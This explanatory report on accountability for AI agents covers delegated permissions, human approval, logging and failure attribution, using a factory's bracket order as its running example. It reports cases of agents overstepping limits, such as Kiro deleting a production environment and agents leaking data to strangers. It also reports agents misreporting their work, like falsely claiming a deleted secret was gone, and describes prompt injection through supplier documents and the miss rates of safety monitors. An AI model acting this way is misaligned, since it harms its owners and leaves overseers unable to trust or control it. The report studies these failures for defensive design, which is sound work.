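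The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on which one caused the outage. Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment if its access had been narrower, but an experienced engineer with the same access probably wouldn't have deleted it just to fix a bug. Amazon is right that the access settings were at fault, but so was the agent's decision to delete the environment, which led to the outage.

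Under delegated authority, Kiro could have done only what both it and the engineer were allowed to do. This might have prevented the outage if Kiro's own permissions had been narrower than the engineer's. Thakker recommends a similar division for agents that change servers. The agent may propose a change, but applying it requires a separate permission and the same review as a human's change. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that it also saw the lack of review by a second person as part of the problem.

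A log naming both Kiro and the engineer would have shown that Kiro issued the command under the engineer's authority. It wouldn't have settled whether the engineer, the team that set the permissions or Kiro's designers should answer for it. Whichever of them is responsible, Amazon answers to the customers who lost the service, because it employed the engineer, set the permissions and built the agent.

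### Agents of Chaos

These incidents involved agents working for the people who had given them access. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when other people make requests. They set up six agents with the open-source software OpenClaw, four running the model Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual computer and access to email and the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

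The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. The agents mostly obeyed people who weren't their owners, unless a request looked openly harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email that contained it. In other cases, people impersonated an agent's owner, or agents passed unsafe practices on to one another. The agents did resist some attempts, such as a request to help forge emails.

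In one case, a researcher asked an agent she didn't own to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so with her approval it wiped its own mail setup. It then claimed the secret was gone, but the owner found the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues didn't try to measure how often. They also gave the agents far more freedom than a careful company would. The software was at an early stage, and its scheduled tasks often failed to run.

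The agents had their own accounts, so a separate identity isn't enough. They had no reliable way to verify who was asking, and their accounts let them do whatever they were persuaded to do. If the mail provider had required a token naming the owner before releasing any message, a stranger's request would have failed however persuasive it was. The provider would also have to refuse any unrestricted credential of the agent's own, because the agent could use it to bypass that check.

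### Permission and intention

Suppose the order system receives two orders for 100 brackets. The buyer wanted the first. The second came from an instruction that somebody hid in a supplier's document, which the purchasing agent read during another job for her. Both orders carry valid tokens naming her and the same two agents. The tokens prove that the agents had permission to order, but not that she wanted both orders.

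The false recall is an even harder case because there was no attack. The manufacturer wanted its agent to replace recalled parts, and the agent had permission to do so. Nobody wanted 500 replacements for good brackets, but no field in a token could show that.

More specific permissions are better evidence of what a person wanted. In another example from Biometric Update, an employee called Emily asks an agent for access to a dashboard. The agent shows her the exact request, and once she confirms it, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the single action she allowed. The permission works once and expires if unused. The record is good evidence that Emily wanted what the agent requested, provided the agent can't press the confirmation button itself and she read what she confirmed.

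The purchasing agent places its weekly orders without a request, so the manufacturer can't trace them to a person who asked for them. To find out why the agent ordered 500 brackets, the manufacturer needs the notice the agent read and the stock count it changed, both linked to the order by a shared reference number.

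## Deciding when a person must approve an action

A buyer might have stopped the order for 500 replacement brackets if the purchasing agent had needed her approval. But approval helps only if she really checks the order, and experiments from 2026 suggest that people often don't.

An organisation can have a person approve every action, approve only the high-impact ones, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards.

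| Arrangement | What it catches | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | A single action that looks wrong, before it does harm | Minutes per action, while the agent waits | Requests are numerous and similar, or the harm builds up over several harmless-looking steps |
| Approve high-impact actions | Large payments, deletions and unusual orders, before they happen | Much less time, plus the work of writing and testing a sorting rule | The rule puts a harmful action in the wrong group |
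| Watch and interrupt | An agent that is heading in the wrong direction | Somebody's continuous attention | One fast action does the damage, or the watcher's mind wanders |
| Review afterwards | Repeated mistakes and patterns across many actions | Some time, whenever it suits the reviewer | Nobody can undo the action, or the records are incomplete |

IMDA recommends requiring a person's advance approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. The test for unusual actions matters most for the false recall, because an order worth €4,000 may be too small to count as high-stakes but is five times the normal weekly quantity.

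*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watch the output and step in when needed. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, which 65% gave. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching is better for keeping work on course than for preventing sudden damage, because an agent can go in the wrong direction for many minutes, but a deletion may take only a second.

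### Ten hours of review a day

Suppose the manufacturer gives its agent more work, such as matching invoices and answering suppliers' emails, so it now proposes 300 actions a day. A proper review takes two minutes, because the buyer has to look at what the agent read and what the action will set off. Reviewing all 300 would take ten hours, and if she has only one hour, she can spend just 12 seconds on each.

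If software sends a reviewer only the riskiest 10% of 300 actions, she has 30 to review, which takes an hour. The other 270 go ahead without review, so safety depends on how well the software sorts the actions. Waymo's remote staff are in a similar position, because they mostly see the situations that a car's software sends them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for this kind of sorting step. Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. A separate model checks nearly everything else and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. In the company's own tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined,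 the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action.

If three of the 300 daily actions were harmful and the manufacturer's software also missed 17% of them, one harmful action would go ahead unseen about every two days. The buyer could look for these by checking a random 15 of the 270, which would take another half hour and give her a 1 in 18 chance of picking any particular action. She would have a 44% chance of finding a mistake that the agent repeats daily within ten days, but she would probably miss one that happens only once.

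Single mistakes are easier to catch by comparing the agent's records with something it can't change. A weekly count of the shelves would find 500 good brackets that the records list as unusable, and a bank statement would show a payment to the wrong account. Otherwise, a supplier's complaint may reveal the mistake. An action should therefore skip the buyer's review only if people could still undo it by the time one of these checks would reveal a mistake. The buyer should review the bracket order because the robot finishes cutting within hours.

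Many organisations may not have such checks. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they log or audit what their agents do.

### How well people check a machine's work

Researchers knew long before language models that people are poor at supervising machines that usually work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents.

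Later studies described two related problems. Complacency means watching a machine less closely because it has been reliable. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it, or overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

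Anthropic's own recent data on its product Claude Code are consistent with this. The company first reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Experienced users also don't simply stop supervising when they turn on automatic approval, since they interrupt the agent more often.

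An experiment in the same article is more informative. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

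The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. Anthropic also benefits commercially if its agent can run without interruptions. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for careful professionals. But the drop during a session is consistent with people tiring of prompts, and the artificial setting explains it less well because the setting didn't change.

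In *Looks Fine to Me*, an independent laboratory study, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with finished work. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the visible checks, although the researchers had warned participants that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

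A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught half of the hidden defects in tasks right after one, but only 1 in 11 when one correct task came in between. Those numbers are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people review agents' actions closely either. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of the developers in their sample often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The data are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

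### What a real check requires

A reviewer has to see what an action will do, not just the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine whatever the script contains. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands and their side effects in ordinary words.

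That may not help if the harm builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some supplier invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file and then request approval to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

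The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
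| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than in ordinary work, so the volunteers were probably more suspicious than a buyer would be after weeks of sensible orders. Even with the best screen, they approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

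A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they felt surer of the agent's answer when they had missed an error.

Reviewers also need enough time. IMDA suggests tracking how long they take and how often they reject or change an action, since very quick answers and very few rejections may mean they are approving without looking. If the buyer clears her 30 requests in five minutes, she has spent an average of ten seconds on each and can't have checked much.

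The buyer also needs a workable way to refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If she can only reject the order for 500 brackets, the agent may propose five orders of 100. She should be able to block all replacement orders until the supplier confirms the recall. Refusing also mustn't count against her, or she becomes little more than a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for actions she wasn't free to stop. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved.

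To check whether she is paying attention, the manufacturer could slip in test cases, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. Once a day, the software might show her a fake order with an obvious mistake, and cancel it whatever she clicks. If she catches 12 of 20 in a month, her true detection rate could still be between about 39% and 78%, so measuring it well would take several months or a larger team. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed cases with a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to rate staff. Their recommendations draw on earlier research, but they haven't tested the whole set on people supervising agents.

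### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces part of the article, which requires that overseers can:

- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
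- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage, where in most cases two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a company might comply by having someone monitor the system and giving them a reliable way to stop it. The duty concerning automation bias looks weak given the 2010 review, because people can know about the bias and still be subject to it.

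Most of the agents discussed so far aren't high-risk under the Act. The bracket purchasing agent, for example, fits none of the listed uses. The list does include agents that screen job applicants, and it may include one that draws up shift rotas if it allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. It also covers safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as water supply and road traffic. Like the Act's other detailed duties, Article 14 doesn't apply directly to factory machines or to driverless cars, which come under separate EU rules for approving vehicles.

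For the listed uses, such as employment, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the July 2026 amendment that changed the rules for machinery postponed them to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Freshfields, the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance weren't going to be ready in time. Until those dates, Article 14 doesn't bind companies that use high-risk agents, but they can treat it as a design target.

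### Whether to drop routine approval

Anthropic has largely given up on having people routinely approve its coding agent's actions. On 14 August 2026 it began making an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Anthropic argues that people approve almost everything, miss most dangerous commands and find the prompts so tiresome that they switch them off. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks bypassed. The automated check's results didn't get worse as sessions grew longer.

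The company also reports on sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have been doing different kinds of work. An AI model also graded the harm.

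Defenders of human approval can accept most of these figures and still disagree about the remedy. Mitchell and colleagues blame the way companies design prompts and organise the work, and argue that supervisors lose the skills they need as agents do more of it. They also argue that nobody has yet shown that better-behaved models can make supervision unnecessary. A model that checks another model from the same company may miss some of the same problems, while a buyer who knows the supplier can notice something neither model would.

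The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its figures also suggest that people's time is better spent reviewing plans than single requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of single permission requests. Some of that difference must be because plans contain more to object to, but people probably also think harder about a whole plan than about the fiftieth command. The manufacturer could therefore have the buyer approve a purchasing plan every Monday and let software check each order against it. An order for 500 brackets on a Tuesday would fall outside the plan, and she would see it as one of a few exceptions instead of one of 300 requests.

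## Recording actions and finding the step that caused a failure

A buyer who only checks exceptions to a weekly purchasing plan will still miss some bad orders. If 500 unwanted brackets arrive, somebody has to find out whether the cause was the false notice, the agent's handling of it or a missing limit. That takes records from several companies and often an experiment, because records show what happened before a failure but not which part of it caused the failure.

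### What to record

A trace is a time-ordered record that links each of an agent's actions to the request that led to it. For the bracket order, it should contain at least the following.

| Record | In the bracket order | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The standing instruction to keep brackets in stock | What the agent was supposed to do |
| Identity and authority | The agent's own identity and the permission it used | Whether it was allowed to do it |
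| Model and version | The model, its standing instructions, tools and settings | What an investigator would have to run again |
| Inputs | The full recall notice and the stock count, as the agent received them | What information the agent had |
| Tool calls | The change from 600 to 100, the order for 500, and the replies from each system | What the agent did |
| Approvals | Who approved the order, what the screen showed and how long they took | What the approver could have known |
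| Machine or vehicle state | The robot's program, speed and position, or the lorry's location and speed | What happened physically |

Companies may want to store only what an agent wrote and did, because its inputs take up a lot of space. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how missing inputs affect failure investigations. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, including everything each agent received at each step, and had experts label the step that caused each failure. An AI investigator with the full traces identified the step the experts had labelled 30% of the time. This fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without the inputs or the description of the system. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%.

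Recording complete inputs is risky because they may include passwords, customer details and supplier prices. The logging software should mask passwords and keys before it writes an entry. It can also store a long document once and then refer to it by a hash, a short code calculated from the contents.

### Linking records across companies

A shared trace identifier lets investigators find all the entries for one job. Under the web standard Trace Context, each request carries a 32-character code for the whole job and a 16-character code for the step that sent it. If the supplier copies the 32-character code into the cutting job and the haulier copies it into the lorry booking, one search at each company finds every entry that followed from the order.

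The chain breaks when information passes through a stored record instead of a message. A clerk types the false notice at 8:00, and the agent reads it at 9:00 as part of a different job with a different code. The portal and the stock database should therefore store every value with the code of the job that last changed it. An investigator can then trace the order back to the stock count, then to the notice, and then to the clerk's session.

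Clocks are another problem. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the order of events from several sources can itself be a matter of dispute. Suppose the manufacturer's log has the order leaving at 9:00:06.0 and the supplier's log has it arriving at 9:00:04.2, which is impossible. The supplier's software replied at 9:00:04.4 by its own clock, and the manufacturer received the reply at 9:00:06.6. The difference between the clocks is roughly the average of the two apparent journey times, with the reply counted backwards:

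((4.2 − 6.0) + (4.4 − 6.6)) / 2 = −2.0 seconds

The supplier's clock is therefore about two seconds slow. The two messages spent a total of 0.4 seconds in transit, so this estimate can be off by at most 0.2 seconds. That is accurate enough for tracing an order and a lorry, but possibly not for a robot that drops something a tenth of a second after a command. Companies should synchronize their clocks beforehand and log the remaining error. If the clocks are too imprecise, investigators still know that each message was sent before it was received.

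Records also have to be hard to alter unnoticed. A common method is to include the previous entry's hash in each log entry. If somebody later changes the order quantity in one entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the manufacturer should send the latest hash to the supplier every hour. These hashes help reveal changes made after the software writes an entry, but not errors in the original entry, such as a wrong weight.

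Companies should agree by contract on access to each other's logs before anything goes wrong. The contract could require each company to preserve its logs as soon as another reports an incident, and to hand over all entries with a given job code within a day. The supplier would have to share only the entries for that job, not open its whole system. Without such a clause, the manufacturer may have to wait for a court to order disclosure.

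### Factory, vehicle and software records

Existing recorders were mostly built for machines without agents, and each leaves out something an investigator of an agent would want.

| Recorder | What it stores | When it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory controller log | Sensor readings, commands, alarms and program changes, often to the millisecond | Continuously, but it may soon overwrite old entries | Why a command arrived |
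| Vehicle event data recorder | Speed, braking and steering in the seconds around a crash | When it detects a crash | What the driving software detected, and any failure without a crash |
| Automated-driving recorder | When the system switched on or off, asked a driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre | At each of these events | Camera images and most of the software's decisions |
| Software trace | Requests, inputs, model output and tool calls | At each step | What a machine physically did after the command |

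An event data recorder would be of little use in investigating the San Francisco blackout or the Austin school bus case, because nothing collided. The US standard for these recorders has long covered only the last five seconds before a crash, although a 2024 amendment extends this to 20 seconds for newer cars. UN rules for automated lane keeping require an automated-driving recorder to hold at least 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a tenth of a second mainly because Uber's software had kept far more detailed logs. A company that operates driverless cars therefore usually holds the best evidence about its own failures.

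In a factory, investigators need both the software trace and the controller log. If an agent requests a speed of 2 m/s for a robot arm and the safety function caps it at 1 m/s, someone reading only the software trace would think the arm moved twice as fast as it did.

### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Developers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. These duties start on the same delayed dates as those for human oversight.

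The Act largely leaves open what the logs must contain. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include details such as the times of each use, the database searched and the people who checked the match. It doesn't require a shared job code or a minimum clock accuracy, so two companies could both comply and still be unable to combine their records. The bracket agent isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require the manufacturer to log anything.

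Six months may also be too short for physical products. A bracket made from the wrong steel could crack after a year, when the log that would explain the failure has already been deleted. The Machinery Regulation is stricter for software with a safety function, requiring manufacturers to be able to keep data on the software's decisions for a year. A sensible retention period depends on how long a mistake can stay hidden, although privacy law may require a company to delete personal details sooner.

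### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

An agent's explanation of why it did something is not guaranteed to describe the process that led to the action. Asking for one is the quickest way to investigate, and the answer is usually fluent, but a language model produces it in the same way as any other text.

In 2025, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether AI models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator can't tell from a single explanation whether it is complete.

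*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models could read logs of failed runs and name the step that caused the failure. On one set of logs, Qwen 7B was right at most 14% of the time, while a simple classifier trained on its internal activity identified the right step 48% of the time. The model's internal activity therefore contained information that its answers left out, although the classifier had learned from labelled examples and might have picked up patterns that the model itself never used.

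Small details that an explanation would probably omit can also change what an agent does. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that moved a wrong claim, word for word, from a model's own reasoning into a message from a user or a tool. This raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

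An agent's account of what it did needs checking too. In several of the cases Shapira and colleagues documented, agents reported a task as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. The manufacturer should therefore log the stock count before and after each change rather than rely on the agent's message that it has updated the count. The agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping because they can suggest what to test.

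### Replaying the failure

A timeline may show that the agent read the notice, changed the stock count and placed the order, but it would show the same sequence if the notice had made no difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether one event caused another or merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to run the agent again from a saved state, changing only the suspected cause.

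For the bracket order, the manufacturer could do this with a copy of its purchasing software that sends no real orders:

1. Restore the agent, the stock records and the portal to their state just before the agent read the notice.
2. Let the agent continue unchanged ten times, and count how often it orders 500 brackets.
3. Restore the same state, correct the batch number in the notice, and run the agent another ten times.
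4. Compare the two counts.

If the agent orders 500 brackets in nine of the unchanged runs and none of the corrected ones, the false notice affected the order. Repeating the runs matters because a language model may produce different outputs from the same starting point.

Results from a few runs can be misleading. Suppose the manufacturer also suspects that a standing instruction never to run out of parts caused the order. The agent places the order in four of five runs with the instruction and one of five without it. If the instruction had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in ten.

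To measure the notice's whole effect, the investigator also has to start the replay before the agent acted on it. If the investigator deletes the notice but starts the replay after the agent has changed the stock count, the records will still list 500 good brackets as unusable. The agent may order replacements for that reason alone, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the notice didn't cause the order.

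Restoring the starting point exactly is hard because the saved data may leave out something that affects later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each one and had a fixed program, with no language model, continue from there. The restored copies matched the saved data, but what followed differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved data had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool would fail next. When the researchers saved that position too, all 24 continuations matched the original run.

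Comparing the copies wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they all had the same wrong position and agreed every time. Checking only the final result wouldn't have revealed it either, because the program kept retrying and always reached the same result. An investigator should therefore first replay the run unchanged and compare it with the original log step by step.

An exact replay may be impossible if the model runs on its developer's servers, because the manufacturer can't fix the random choices there and the developer may have withdrawn that version of the model. The best remaining option is to compare how often the order occurs over many runs. A changed run may also request information that the original didn't, such as another supplier's price, so the copy needs working software behind each tool, not just recorded replies.

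### Can models find the step?

Investigators increasingly need software just to read the records. When agents running OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, investigators had to analyse over 70,000 messages and files. Raj, Lee and colleagues note in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) that the investigators needed repeated passes, each of which found evidence that earlier ones had missed.

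*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) was the first major test of whether language models could find the step that caused a failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents were trying to answer questions that required web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One, which produced much longer logs.

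Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They looked for a "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed, and chose the earliest if there were several. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. These averages cover both kinds of system, and runs with and without the correct answer to the original question.

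| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's best-known results, 53.5% accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 14.2% in naming the step that caused the failure, therefore come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o name the agent, but with this method it did worse than chance at naming the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in naming the step.

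Models have improved a great deal since then. In tests that Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step most often in logs from generated systems (52%), and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in logs from Magentic-One (39%). Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent, with 67% on the first set and 82% on the second. The best single model at finding the step averaged 44% across the two sets, about three times the 2025 result.

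Those figures seem to come from only 63 generated logs and 28 from Magentic-One, since every percentage matches a whole number of cases out of those totals. If so, the true rate behind the 39% could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 59%. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so the answers may be in newer models' training data.

On nearly the full benchmark, *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 45% on the generated logs and 33% on the others. It uses a separate program trained on the internal activity of a language model as the model read about 2,500 successful and failed runs. The best competing method tested, which draws a graph of causes from the log, reached 40% and 24%. ReCast also scored 91% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but only after training on data from that benchmark. Who&When Pro's logs average 7.5 steps, and each failure comes from one known error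 inserted into a successful run. Real failures are rarely this simple, so the 33% is a better guide to what a company could expect from its own logs.

Searching more thoroughly helps models find the cause of a failure in a long record. Raj and colleagues tested diagnosis on 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), over 100 times as long as those in Who&When. They told a model to challenge its own diagnosis and look for evidence it hadn't yet read. Over four rounds, Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score, which falls when a model misses causes or names false ones, rose from 0.47 to 0.61. Asking it to reconsider, without those instructions, raised the score only to 0.48. On short logs, the extra rounds often turned correct answers into wrong ones because there was little evidence left to find.

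The remaining mistakes are more likely when the original error came early in the run. *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, correctly located 54% to 57% of errors made in the middle of a run but only 19% to 26% of those made in the first fifth. It often chose a later step, where the effects of the error became visible. If a model identifies the order for 500 brackets as the cause, it is therefore worth checking what the agent read before that step.

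In *DataTrace* (2026), GPT-5 found 88% of causes that were one link away from the symptom and 67% of those three links away. It did slightly worse on silent errors, where a value was wrong but nothing visibly broke. It usually detected the wrong value but couldn't confirm a single cause. A false stock count is a silent error, since no alarm sounds when 600 becomes 100.

### What counts as the right answer

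Some of the disagreement between a model and the experts may arise because a run has several plausible points of failure, not because the model is wrong. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports such runs in Who&When. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the step where a run first went wrong from the step where a correction would have prevented the failure. In the bracket order, the run went wrong when the agent treated the notice as true, but a limit on the order would still have prevented the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for this by letting experts give more than one valid answer.

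A diagnosis can be scored without experts' labels by replaying the failed run. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock. A model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the state before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue, five times in all. They also ran the agent five times from the same point with its original action, and subtracted that success rate from the rate with the replacement, so that the model got no credit when the agent would have recovered by luck.

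Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate on 62 failures by 51 percentage points. None of the differences between models was statistically reliable, and there were five failures that no model could repair. The agents that failed were small models, so their errors may have been easier to fix than a stronger agent's.

Models that were good at explaining a failure weren't always good at preventing one. Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs as they happened, with one chance to replace an action before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the worst of the five at intervening. The software a manufacturer uses to investigate bad orders may therefore not be able to stop them.

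Current tools are good enough to suggest where to look, especially if they list several candidates. They are too unreliable to settle a dispute between companies, so an investigator should confirm the suggested step by replaying it.

### When two errors are each enough

Changing one step at a time can fail completely if two things went wrong. Suppose another robot at the bracket supplier lifts boxes onto a conveyor. A stock agent records each box's weight, and a scheduling agent sets the robot's speed. The gripper's controller applies a holding force of 15 newtons for each recorded kilogram. About 10 of those newtons counter gravity, and the rest are for acceleration.

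At the normal speed of 0.5 m/s, the arm accelerates at 2 m/s², so an 8 kg box needs 8 × (10 + 2) = 96 newtons. At 1 m/s, the arm has to reach twice the speed over the same six centimetres, which quadruples the acceleration to 8 m/s². The box then needs 144 newtons.

| Recorded weight | Speed | Holding force | Force needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg, correct | 0.5 m/s | 120 N | 96 N | The box stays in the gripper |
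| 6 kg, wrong | 0.5 m/s | 90 N | 96 N | The robot drops it |
| 8 kg, correct | 1 m/s | 120 N | 144 N | The robot drops it |
| 6 kg, wrong | 1 m/s | 90 N | 144 N | The robot drops it |

One afternoon the stock agent wrongly records the box's weight as 6 kg, the scheduling agent raises the speed to 1 m/s, and the robot drops the box. Under the but-for test, which courts commonly use, an action caused a harm only if the harm wouldn't have happened without it. Either the wrong weight or the higher speed would have made the robot drop the box, so correcting only one of them wouldn't have prevented the fall. Under the test, then, neither agent caused the fall, although the box clearly fell because of what they did.

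Failure benchmarks have the same difficulty. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one that, if corrected alone, would turn failure into success. No such step exists in this example. Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, unless a later component was supposed to catch the mistake. Their method would probably single out whichever agent acted first, which seems arbitrary when the other agent's error was just as serious.

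An investigator can find the steps that caused a failure by changing steps in pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Twenty suspicious steps make 190 pairs, or 950 runs at five runs per pair. Using the physics of the gripper to narrow down the candidates first takes far fewer runs.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that handles such cases. It starts with a model of how the events depend on one another. Let *W* be 1 if the recorded weight is wrong, *S* be 1 if the speed is raised, and *D* be 1 if the robot drops the box. The model is then

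*D* = max(*W*, *S*)

because either error is enough. All three variables were in fact 1.

In their 2005 version, an event is a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some suitable change to the other events, even if the outcome doesn't depend on it in the actual situation. If the speed is set back to normal (*S* = 0), the robot still drops the box with the wrong weight but not with the right one, so the wrong weight is a cause. The same reasoning with *W* = 0 shows that the raised speed is also a cause.

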